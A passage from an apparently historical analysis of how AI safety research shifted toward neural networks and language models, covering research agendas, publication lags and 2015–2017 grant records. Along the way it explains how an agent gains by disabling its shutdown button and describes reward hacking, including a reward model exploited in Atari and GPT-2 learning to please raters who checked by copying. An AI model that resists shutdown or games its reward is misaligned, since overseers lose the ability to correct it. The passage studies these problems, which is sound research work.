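| Yudkowsky, first 22 pages | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, chapter 1 | Yes, pp. 9–11 | Yes, as one method among many | Transparency only, p. 11 | No |
| Soares and Fallenstein | No | No | Yes, section 4, p. 9 | On learning values, not on neural networks |
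| Russell and colleagues | Yes, section I.C.1 | No | Yes, sections I.C.1 and II.B | In general terms |

The research priorities of 2015 could count as the first proposals under a loose definition, but they do not include a named experiment or a plan for a project on neural networks.

### The off switch, for an ideal agent and for a network

One problem in MIRI's agenda changes a lot when the agent is a trained network. On page 8, Soares and Fallenstein asked for preferences that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press.

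Suppose an ideal agent gets a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from shutting down. There is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and the agent can disable the button, which lowers its utility by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. If it disables the button, it is sure to finish and gets $10 - 1 = 9$, so it disables the button.

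Stuart Armstrong of FHI had suggested compensating the agent for shutting down. If shutdown is also worth 10, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 10, and disabling it gains the agent nothing. But if the compensation is 12, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. The compensation therefore has to equal exactly what the agent would have gained by carrying on. Soares and Fallenstein considered this a partial solution and wanted more mathematical work on it.

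If the agent is a network like DQN, it has no written utility function to edit. Its trainers can give it a reward of 10 whenever someone presses the button, but the network only learns approximate values. It might estimate 10.4 for having the button pressed and 9.9 for carrying on, and then it would press the button even though the trainers had set the rewards correctly. It may also meet buttons that look different from those in training, and the correct training rewards don't determine what it will do then.

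For a network, the problem is to find training that makes it leave the off switch alone, even in situations the training did not cover. Part of this problem can be studied by experiment. Once DQN's design was public in December 2013, a small team could have trained a network on some levels of a simple game with an off switch and tested it on others. The mathematical version would still have helped them choose which rewards to try first.

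### Whether silence shows neglect

Critics can argue from these texts that the AI risk community neglected neural networks. The texts were meant to set out what mattered most for the safety of advanced AI, and two of them contain little or nothing about neural networks, which were transforming the field. Writers who thought the technology important would presumably have mentioned it.

The strength of this argument depends partly on timing. Yudkowsky's report came out when deep learning's best-known success was labelling photographs, and he last revised it in September 2013, three months before the DQN preprint. Bostrom's figures for Go date from 2012, and a book takes time to print. The omission in MIRI's agenda is harder to excuse, because by then DQN had been public for a year and Google had bought the company that made it.

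An author's failure to mention neural networks also means more if the author named comparable methods. Soares and Fallenstein did not mention neural networks, but they did discuss genetic algorithms, inverse reinforcement learning and a set of programs that cooperate by proving theorems about one another's code. They chose methods that illustrated the problems they described.

However, they explained several of their choices. They left out program verification, despite calling it crucial, because many people were already working on it (page 11). They preferred neglected problems that AI researchers would not solve in the normal course of their work. A critic may disagree with this policy, but they had thought it through, so "neglect" is the wrong word for it. The weakness is that when they applied the policy to computer vision, they treated vision as a skill that AI systems would acquire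 and did not ask who would study the safety of systems built with the same techniques.

### Whether the arguments hold for any method

MIRI argued in its defence that its research did not depend on how engineers would build advanced AI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the page that introduces a retitled edition of the agenda, states that MIRI worked on basic concepts likely to be useful whatever the design, because little was known about how such systems would be designed.

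The defence is fairly strong for the warnings about AI behaviour. Yudkowsky argued that a very capable AI could have almost any goal, and he supported this by describing how to build one. A system that can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips is connected to something that carries those actions out. The argument works equally well whether the first part is a neural network or a theorem prover, but it does require that the finished system choose actions by their expected results.

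The defence is weaker for the research problems, because their authors often had a particular kind of machine in mind. The clearest case is *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, from 2012. When Muehlhauser and Helm discussed an advanced AI's goal system, they meant a future AI with a utility function over states of the world. They stated in a note that they did not mean "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". A reinforcement learning agent of that kind, they wrote, might seize control of its own reward, and might never become superintelligent because it had no model of itself. DQN, which appeared a year or so later, was this kind of agent.

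By December 2014, Soares and Fallenstein thought that agents built to optimise their own observations, which would include agents that seek reward through those observations, might well become superintelligent. But they doubted that anyone could align such agents with human interests (page 4). MIRI's writers had earlier doubted that such agents would be powerful. Neither doubt gave them much reason to experiment on existing agents.

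Some less obvious assumptions also fit hand-written programs better than neural networks. On page 8 of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that correcting a modern AI system simply meant shutting it down and modifying its source code. That is true of a chess program, but a trained network's source code is short and describes how the network learns. Most of what the network has learned is in millions of weights that nobody wrote. In a footnote on page 10 of his report, Yudkowsky likewise expected deliberately designed AI to be easier to improve than the brain, which he compared to a mass of undocumented code. A network is much easier to copy and alter than a brain, but a programmer who looks at its weights may not understand it any better.

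Russell and colleagues similarly assumed that agents would have separate modules for predicting the world, judging outcomes and choosing actions, and hoped to verify them one at a time. DQN isn't divided this way, so it has no separate prediction module to check.

In their discussion section, Soares and Fallenstein considered that AI might work for reasons its makers don't quite understand (page 11). They granted that such a system might become superintelligent, but thought it unlikely that anyone could align it. They wanted theory to come first so that engineers could build something safer and better understood. They were not claiming that their research would apply to every method, and they accepted that it might prove irrelevant.

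Taylor and colleagues (2016) soon applied two of the agenda's categories, specifying values and tolerating errors, to machine learning systems. The problem of training data that doesn't settle important distinctions applied to neural networks almost unchanged, but the work on agents that trust one another's proofs had no obvious counterpart, because neural networks don't produce proofs.

Some members of the community already thought that it mattered how AI was built. In June 2015, Jacob Cannell argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, posted on LessWrong, that the brain is largely a general learning system rather than a collection of specialised parts designed by evolution. On that view, a large trained network is a likely route to human-level AI, and safety researchers should expect its abilities and aims to come mostly from training. They could still use a theory of ideal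 agents to decide what to look for in such a system, but they would have to train networks to find out whether it was there.

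## How research agendas changed from 2016 to 2021

In the summer of 2016, a group at Google and other mainstream institutions published a research agenda that framed AI safety in terms of machine learning, and MIRI published another. Over the next five years, safety researchers moved from studying imaginary robots to studying agents that play video games, and then language models.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

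*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) examined how to prevent accidents in machine learning, which it defined as harmful behaviour that the designers did not intend. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The authors thought that talk of superintelligence could make the discussion too speculative, and they wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They illustrated five of these problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

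| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. |
| Reward hacking | It gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision. |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every item. |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. |
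| Distributional shift | It cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors. |

The vase shows why these problems are hard. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking vases but can't list everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the surroundings. In a simple version, the robot maximises

$$R - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

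where $R$ is its reward for cleaning, $d$ measures the difference between the office now ($s_t$) and the office at the start ($s_0$), and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This robot would spare the vase, but it would also try to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better version compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is also hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

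Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments that began with toy problems. To study side effects, researchers could train an agent to move a block through a room full of vases, changing the layout each time, and see whether it learned to avoid the vases without being told to. To study oversight, they could provide the reward on only 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task, then move on to Atari games in which the agent had to ask for its score and could do so only a few times. Amodei and colleagues also wanted simulated worlds in which an agent could earn reward by distorting its own perception, and others with several kinds of hidden danger. Seventeen months later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included a small puzzle to test for side effects. The agent's reward did not depend on whether it had pushed a box into a corner, but a separate score did.

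These experiments help settle which milestone is the fairest starting point. The Atari version needed a network that could learn from the screen, and DQN provided one in December 2013. Nothing in the proposal required AlphaGo. The experiment therefore appeared in a prominent agenda about 30 months after it became practical.

Amodei and colleagues suggested that researchers may have studied side effects and reward hacking so little because side effects matter most in complicated surroundings, and only a fairly sophisticated agent can hack its reward in a dangerous way. That explains why the problems did not seem urgent, but researchers could still have studied simple versions of them in 2014. Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, but Amodei and colleagues noted that its methods for avoiding rare disasters had not yet been tested with deep neural networks.

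### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI announced its own turn to machine learning on 4 May 2016, seven weeks before *Concrete Problems* came out. It planned for half its research team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) to spend most of their time on the new programme for at least a year (MIRI, 2016). This was a clear case of conversion, since people already at MIRI changed their work.

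The agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, followed on 27 July 2016. They cited recent results on Atari and Go as part of their motivation. They warned that a better learner could be worse at the intended task, because it would be better at finding glitches that raise its score. This kind of failure had been visible since at least 2013, the date of one of their examples of a program exploiting a game in this way.

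Three of their eight topics concerned systems that rely on people for guidance. How could a system notice that its training data left a question open, imitate a person reliably, or help a person judge its work? The other five concerned systems that act with less supervision:

- giving a system goals about the world itself and not just about what its sensors report
- teaching it cautious concepts that leave out strange borderline cases
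- measuring and limiting its impact
- getting it to stop once it has done a task well enough
- removing its incentives to deceive people or compete for resources.

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem of ambiguous training data with a well-known parable about a neural network trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned only to judge brightness. One remedy is for the system to keep every rule that fits its data and look for a picture that those rules would label differently, such as an American tank in sunshine. Once a person labels the picture, the system can discard the brightness rule. The smiling dolls in MIRI's 2014 agenda illustrated the same problem, but Taylor and colleagues connected it to existing machine learning methods.

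MIRI's researchers still wanted much stronger guarantees than most engineers did, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. A method that is right 95% of the time is not enough if a single error could be catastrophic. They also focused on new research directions, whereas Amodei and colleagues looked for ways to build on existing work. So if a response to deep learning has to include experiments on neural networks, *Concrete Problems* is a better candidate than MIRI's agenda.

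MIRI introduced its machine learning agenda in *New paper* (2016) and planned to divide its time about equally between that agenda and agent foundations. It expected the machine learning work to help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and was built directly on existing techniques. In August, MIRI (2016) forecast only modest progress on the new agenda that year.

MIRI cut back on its machine learning agenda during 2017. It still considered the problems highly important but had found them less obviously tractable than its other work, as it explained in *2017 in review* (2018). It cut back even though its senior staff now thought advanced AI was likely to come sooner than they had expected, as it reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). By MIRI's 2016 reasoning, this strengthened the case for the agenda. MIRI also began studying whether part of an AI system might end up working against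 the goals of the whole, a problem that could arise in trained networks too.

The half-share measure does not capture this reversal. If MIRI followed its plan, work on machine learning reached half of its research in 2016, about 43 months after AlexNet. The measure uses only the date when the share first reaches half, so MIRI would count as having responded even though it pulled back from that work a year later.

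### Christiano's case for studying existing methods

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, made a more general argument in November 2016. He argued that people might build human-level AI by extending existing methods, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI. He thought that nobody knew how to align such a system (make it do what its operators intend), and that people wouldn't necessarily find out while building it. He concluded that safety researchers should make this case a priority. The argument needs prosaic AI to be only a reasonable possibility, not the most likely outcome, because researchers preparing for it can start work on something close to the real system.

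Soares and Fallenstein had considered the same possibility and concluded that theory should come first. Christiano was more hopeful that people could align such systems. One reason he gave in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* was that many problems about algorithms turn out to be either solvable within a century or provably impossible. He therefore thought it fairly likely that the safety problems would be easy.

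He also had a lower standard of success. By his account, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. A method that works on the next few generations of AI can serve his aim, but may be of little use to someone who wants a permanent guarantee. The disagreement about whether to study neural networks was therefore partly about what the research had to achieve.

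Christiano's role also makes the 2016 responses less independent than they look. Taylor and colleagues credited conversations with him for some of their topics, so the three publications in six months may partly reflect his influence on several groups.

### DeepMind's plan for learning what people want

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a plan built around one method. A video game comes with a score, but most useful tasks do not, so they proposed training two systems. A reward model learns from a person's feedback to predict which results that person will like, and an agent uses reinforcement learning to get a high rating from the reward model.

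The plan assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, as it can learn to recognise cats, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues supported the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick.

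Some results are too complicated for a person to judge without help. For these cases, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) suggested using one agent to help people train the next. For example, a person training an agent to write fantasy novels can't read thousands of drafts, but other agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of those tasks is simpler than writing a novel. Whether small errors would grow from one agent to the next was an open question.

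Leike and colleagues called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the method. They reproduced an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it and then trained a new agent to maximize its ratings. The ratings kept rising while the agent's actual score in the game collapsed, because the agent had learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct such mistakes as they appear.

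DeepMind published its agenda in late 2018, 59 months after its DQN preprint. Its researchers had started safety work on neural networks earlier, and the agenda drew on experiments that some of them had helped to publish in 2017. The agenda is therefore better evidence of what they considered important at the time than of when they started that work. The transformer was already 17 months old, but the successful experiments they cited came from games, small grid worlds and simulated movement. They listed natural language as one of ten approaches to improving their method.

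### Training GPT-2 on human preferences

Language models became the subject of a safety experiment in September 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used reward models to change the behaviour of GPT-2. All eight authors worked at OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and three of the eight had co-written the GPT-2 paper.

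They started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million weights and tried two kinds of task. In one, the network continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In the other, it summarised news articles or posts from the website Reddit. Hired workers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The reward model gave each output $y_i$ for a text $x$ a score $r(x, y_i)$, and treated the chance that a worker would pick output $b$ as

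$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

For example, if the four scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the reward model gives the highest-scoring output a 53% chance of being picked. Training adjusted the scores to make the workers' choices as likely as possible.

Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce text with high scores. It could do this by drifting into gibberish that the reward model happened to like, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

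$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original network's probability of producing the text and $\pi$ is the new network's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value they used for news articles, a summary that the new network is 100 times more likely to produce than the original loses 0.46 from its reward, almost half a standard deviation of the scores for the original network's outputs. In a test without the penalty, a network rewarded for positive text produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

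The method worked well for style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the new network wrote cheerful continuations that workers preferred to the original network's 88% of the time, and descriptive ones that they preferred 86% of the time. They also preferred its cheerful text 77% of the time to that of a network trained with an automatic classifier of product reviews, so the human feedback contained information that the classifier's scores lacked.

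After 60,000 comparisons, the network summarized texts mostly by copying whole sentences from them. Workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news, but they liked a copy of the first three sentences even better. Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original GPT-2.

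Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers had checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences because this was quick. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the workers only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement. The network had therefore learned what the workers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted, so the oversight problem described in the cleaning robot example had occurred in a working system.

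A programming mistake caused a more striking failure by reversing the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Training then pushed the network toward the worst possible ratings while keeping its English fluent. The workers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the network soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any worker stop a training run that was going wrong.

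"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (September 2019) gave both safety and usefulness as reasons for its experiment. It argued that people express complicated ideas in language, and that several proposals for overseeing advanced AI depend on people and machines talking to each other. The paper came about 27 months after the transformer and seven months after GPT-2.

### After GPT-3

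GPT-3 came out in May 2020. Ten months later, in March 2021, DeepMind researchers published *Alignment of Language Agents*, which analyzed how a system that acts only through language could still cause harm, for instance by deceiving or manipulating people. In December 2021, Anthropic researchers published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested simple ways of making large language models helpful, honest and harmless, including written instructions and training on human preferences. Anthropic was a new company whose founders had recently left OpenAI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

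By then language models had become a way to study alignment itself, rather than just one possible application of safety methods. The Anthropic researchers treated a general assistant as a test case, much as earlier researchers had used Atari games. Christiano had also turned to language models, leading OpenAI's language model alignment team before he left to work on alignment elsewhere (Filan, 2021).

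### Whether the lag became shorter

The table shows the number of calendar months from a relevant milestone to each publication.

| Publication | Date | Systems discussed | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Reinforcement learners and classifiers | 30 from DQN |
| Taylor and colleagues | July 2016 | More capable versions of existing learning systems | 31 from DQN |
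| Christiano's argument | November 2016 | Advanced AI built with existing methods | 35 from DQN |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018 | Deep reinforcement learners | 59 from DQN |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | GPT-2 | 27 from the transformer, 7 from GPT-2 |
| *Alignment of Language Agents* | March 2021 | Language models that act for people | 10 from GPT-3 |
| *A General Language Assistant* | December 2021 | Large language models | 19 from GPT-3 |

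The delay seems to have fallen from 30 months after DQN to seven after GPT-2, but most of that fall depends on which milestone one uses for language models. The GPT-2 experiment came 27 months after the transformer, almost as long as the wait from DQN to *Concrete Problems*. Counting from the transformer overstates the delay, since in 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate. Counting from GPT-2 understates it, because GPT-2 extended work that OpenAI had already begun, and researchers who had followed that work needed little time to adapt.

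The kind of response also changed. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments, while Ziegler and colleagues carried one out, which normally takes longer, so the gain in speed is larger than it looks. Ziegler and colleagues, who described their approach as a straightforward application of reward learning to language, could move quickly in 2019 partly because researchers in the slower years before had worked out how to train reward models on games and simulated robots.

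Differences in access to the models make the comparison even harder. MIRI's researchers learned about DQN from a paper, like everyone else. Three of the people who trained GPT-2 on human preferences had helped to create it, so they knew about it before the public did and could have started before its release. If they did, a lag counted from the release would understate how long they took. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, so a safety researcher at a university could not have repeated the work on that version in February 2019, however quickly they responded.

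The shorter delays are therefore good evidence that safety research had moved closer to the development of new models, but weaker evidence that safety researchers had become better at recognising important results from outside. Testing the second claim would require data on how soon people without special access began to work on each model, which the papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic can't provide.

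The gap was even shorter in a more recent case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Three months later, in December, OpenAI published *Deliberative Alignment*, which describes a method of training such models to reason about written safety rules before responding. OpenAI's safety researchers could have begun this work while o1-preview was still in development, so the true delay may have been close to zero.

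## What grant records show

Unlike a published agenda, a grant commits money to a named project on a known date. Funders decide before seeing results, so grant records show what funders and applicants expected to be useful. The first large round of AI safety grants, in 2015, shows how much researchers then expected from work on neural networks.

### The 2015 program

After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute called for proposals the same month and planned to spend about $6 million in a first round. According to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and AI policy research centres could apply for up to $2 million. The institute expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth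 to policy, and the rest to education and to law, ethics and economics.

The call listed four research topics in computer science: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is the right one, preventing tampering, and keeping people in control of a running system. These topics apply to any AI method, so applicants could propose work on neural networks, but the call did not particularly encourage it.

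Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July 2015, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced the 37 the institute had chosen, about one in eight. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals without funding, so they added $1,186,000. This money was also more flexible than Musk's contribution, which the institute had to spend at $2 million a year for three years. That schedule made it hard to fund projects lasting only one or two years.

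Accounts of the program give three different totals. The $11 million in the headline of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* covers the whole program, including Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution. The same announcement gives about $7 million for the 37 teams, which fits $6 million from Musk plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000. The $7 million was a planned amount, and the Future of Life Institute (2015) still described it that way in its August newsletter. The institute's later page on the program says it awarded $6.5 million. The institute did not explain the difference in either place. One possible reason is that it paid multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, so a project that stopped early or needed less would have lowered the total.

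### Sorting the 37 projects

The institute published a summary of every project and a longer technical abstract for most. The table sorts the projects by what each team mainly proposed to study or build. A project belongs in the first row only if its summary or abstract names neural networks or deep learning as the system under study. "Other machine learning" covers work on how systems learn or draw conclusions from data, including data about people's choices. The third row covers proofs, logic, game theory and designs for agents. Forecasting and research strategy count as policy, and training, workshops and conferences count as outreach.

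| Subject | Project leaders | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Herd, Li, Sotala | 3 | 8% |
| Other machine learning | Christiano, Conitzer, Dietterich, Ermon, Evans, Liang, Ouyang, Rubinstein, Russell, Veloso, Weld, Ziebart | 12 | 32% |
| Formal or theoretical work on agents | Aiken, Fallenstein, Kumar, Parkes, Platzer, Rossi, Selman, Steunebrink, Weller | 9 | 24% |
| Ethics, law, economics and policy | Asaro, Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Roff, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge | 9 | 24% |
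| Outreach | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach | 4 | 11% |

Another reader might sort several of these projects differently. Aiken's plan to prove that statistical software was correct was partly machine learning. Christiano wanted a system to act as its human overseer would have chosen, which requires predicting people but also raises theoretical questions. Conitzer's plan to build a system that makes moral judgements combined machine learning with philosophy and psychology. Moving such projects between rows would change the second and third counts, but not the first.

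Measured to the first funded safety project on neural networks, the turn to deep learning took 33 months from AlexNet, unless someone finds a grant earlier than these. Neural networks were still far from the half share that the other measure requires, accounting for 8% of all projects and 3 of the 24 technical ones.

That conclusion depends on separating neural networks from the rest of machine learning. The first two rows together make up 15 of the 24 technical projects, or 63%. A defender of the field could argue for this wider count, because several of the twelve other projects addressed problems that neural networks also have. Liang proposed learning methods that would keep working when conditions changed and detect their own failures. Ziebart wanted a system to consider the worst possibility still consistent with its past data, so that it would be less confident in unfamiliar situations.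 Rubinstein planned software for testing whether an attacker could fool a learning system or corrupt its training data.

A critic could answer that a method for learning systems in general may not work on a network with millions of weights, and that somebody has to try it to find out. None of these three applicants mentioned neural networks in their summaries or abstracts. Weld did cite recent success at playing Atari games, probably meaning DQN, as a reason to worry about harmful side effects, so that success had evidently affected how he argued for safety research. But he proposed giving planning and reinforcement learning systems social norms that they would not knowingly break. He did not propose a study of deep networks or mention the one that had made DQN work.

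The planned grants varied widely in size. Bostrom's centre for AI policy, shared between Oxford and Cambridge, was to receive $1.5 million, 21% of the planned $7 million. The four outreach projects were to share $448,807, about 6%, although the institute had expected to spend around 15% on education. Li's project, *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, was to receive $121,642, less than 2%. Two projects on other kinds of machine learning were to receive more, with $255,160 for Liang's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* and $200,000 for Dietterich's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*. Grace (2015) reported one of the smaller grants, $49,310 for a year of forecasting research, in *New funding for AI Impacts*.

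The centre and the outreach projects left about $5.05 million of the planned total for 32 research projects, an average of $158,000 each. Even if Herd and Sotala each received that average, the three projects on neural networks would have had about 6% of the money.

### The three projects on neural networks

Fuxin Li studied convolutional networks, the kind AlexNet had made famous, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. He pointed out that people understood little about why these networks worked, and that changes to an image too slight for a person to see could sharply increase their errors. He wanted to explain how training could produce a network that handles new images well instead of memorising old ones, and to estimate how far to trust each of the network's answers.

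Li's method for the second problem relied on the fact that the pictures a trained network handles well occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pictures. He proposed to measure how far a new picture lies from that region and to lower the confidence estimate as the distance grows. A robot using a network to recognise objects could then avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when its confidence is low.

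Kaj Sotala's project was closer to the AI risk community's older concerns. He argued that an AI system can respect human values only if its concepts are similar to the ones people use to express those values. Deep networks seemed promising because they build complex concepts out of simpler ones, as people appear to do. Sotala planned to review the literature and then try to teach "moral concepts" to existing deep learning systems. He also wanted to find out how much reinforcement learning affects the way people develop concepts and values. Soares and Fallenstein had raised a related worry six months earlier with their example of smiling dolls, but Sotala proposed an experiment with neural networks.

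Seth Herd used a neural network that imitates how the human brain weighs its motives. The network could not do anything useful, but he could put it in a very simple environment and see whether its behaviour stayed stable as it learned. He was looking for drift in the system's motives, and for drift in its concepts that would make the same motives refer to different things. Herd studied this because engineers might copy the brain's approach to motivation in advanced AI. A stricter reader might class the project as neuroscience, which would leave two of the 37 projects, or 5%, on neural networks.

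### What applicants expected

The proposals date from the first half of 2015, around when DQN appeared in *Nature* and well before AlphaGo. Owen Cotton-Barratt stated most clearly an expectation that would have kept people away from neural networks. He expected superintelligent systems to be many years away and did not expect their developers to use "the same architectures we use today". His project would model mathematically how to divide effort between AI safety work for the near and the distant future, and between different possible designs.

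On Cotton-Barratt's assumptions, a study of how AlexNet fails might be worthless by the time it mattered, while theory and a larger pool of trained researchers would keep their value. But he also argued that preparation for an early arrival of advanced AI can only happen now, while other people can join work on distant problems later. He wanted to estimate quantities such as the chance of advanced AI at different dates and people's bias towards problems close at hand. His proposal is evidence that people had thought about this choice in 2015, and that a reasonable person could then expect the architectures of the day to be replaced.

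Researchers who distrusted proofs did not necessarily turn to deep learning either. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, criticised the attempt to prove that self-improving machines would stay safe, arguing that such proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions and that the Löbian obstacle would make a machine lose trust in its successors. He proposed instead a system that makes small, reversible changes to itself and keeps those that experience supports. He would study how it grows under pressure and whether it stays within its constraints. This was an experimental approach to the safety of a learning machine, but his abstract did not mention neural networks.

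The grants do not show what the unsuccessful applicants wanted to do, because their proposals are confidential. The small number of grants for work on neural networks could therefore reflect the panel's views, if it received many such proposals and rejected nearly all of them, or the applicants' interests, if few proposed such work.

Open Philanthropy noticed at the time that few projects were on deep learning. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published that August, called the subject somewhat under-represented and suggested that the application process was partly responsible. The call had offered $100,000 to $500,000, but the institute later told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy guessed, without having had a chance to ask them, that the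 small budgets had made a long application seem not worth the effort.

The rules of the call could have had a similar effect. Only researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions could apply, which excluded DeepMind and Google Brain, where much of the best-known work on deep learning was done. Safety research that a company funds itself also doesn't appear in grant records. *Concrete Problems* had three authors at Google Brain, so a history based only on grants could easily leave out the period's most influential agenda on machine learning.

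The summaries can also be a poor guide to what people did with the money. Jacob Steinhardt's listed project was a summer program for gifted school students, but the 2015 grant program also supported a workshop he helped organise at a leading machine learning conference in June 2016. Participants discussed how to make classifiers withstand deliberate attacks and how to train reinforcement learners to avoid risk. Bostrom's policy centre also held a workshop that covered many technical questions about controlling AI. The program listed 43 publications from its first year or so, none with "deep learning" or "neural network" in its title. A paper can use a neural network without naming it in the title, but there is no sign in the list that the money soon went to more deep learning research than the summaries described.

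### Open Philanthropy's grants of 2016 and 2017

In the next two years, Open Philanthropy made much larger grants, mostly to organisations rather than single projects. Five of these grants totalled $42.25 million, six times the amount planned for the first round of the 2015 program.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Share of the five grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million | 13% |
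| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | 1% |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | 71% |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | 9% |
| MILA, Montreal | 2017 | $2.4 million | 6% |

Stuart Russell led the new Berkeley centre, and MILA was an academic institute for deep learning. OpenAI and MILA, which both worked mainly with neural networks, together received 77% of this money. If all the money given to such organisations counted as funding for safety research on neural networks, the share would have risen from zero in 2016 to 90% in 2017. A half-share measure based on these grants would then date the field's turn to 2017.

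Counting the $30 million grant to OpenAI as safety research would be misleading, because it was general support, which an organisation can spend on anything it does. OpenAI was developing more capable AI as well as studying how to make it safe. Its later work included both GPT-2 and the experiment that trained GPT-2 on human preferences, and the grant could have helped pay for either.

Grants to MIRI are also hard to classify, because general support helped pay for machine learning research, work on agent foundations and running costs. Counting half of each grant as machine learning would fit MIRI's plan for 2016, but MIRI pulled back from that plan in 2017. Even the machine learning research was mostly theoretical, so little of it would count as research on actual neural networks.

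A grant labelled "general support" can also have a specific purpose. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute a separate $100,000 under this label, mainly so that it could organise another call for technical research on AI risk. Sorting grants by title would not show what research that call might fund.

The grant to MILA is the only one of the five that went to a deep learning institute for safety research. Deep learning's share of the money is 6% if only that grant is counted, and 77% if everything OpenAI and MILA received is counted. If OpenAI is left out, MILA received 20% of the remaining $12.25 million. This range is too wide to date the point at which half of safety research concerned neural networks. The grants do show that Open Philanthropy was willing to put most of this money into organisations that built neural networks. The 2015 program's rules had not allowed such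 funding for companies, and its budgets had been too small for funding on this scale.

### The review of the 2015 grants

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) was fairly positive about the 2015 projects, which at that point had been running for about a year and a half. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the program and by then worked for Open Philanthropy, thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and it thought they probably would not have happened without the program.

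Open Philanthropy said in the review that it would probably not have chosen to fund the six projects it classed as policy and strategy. It also thought eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Dewey had little confidence in these ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

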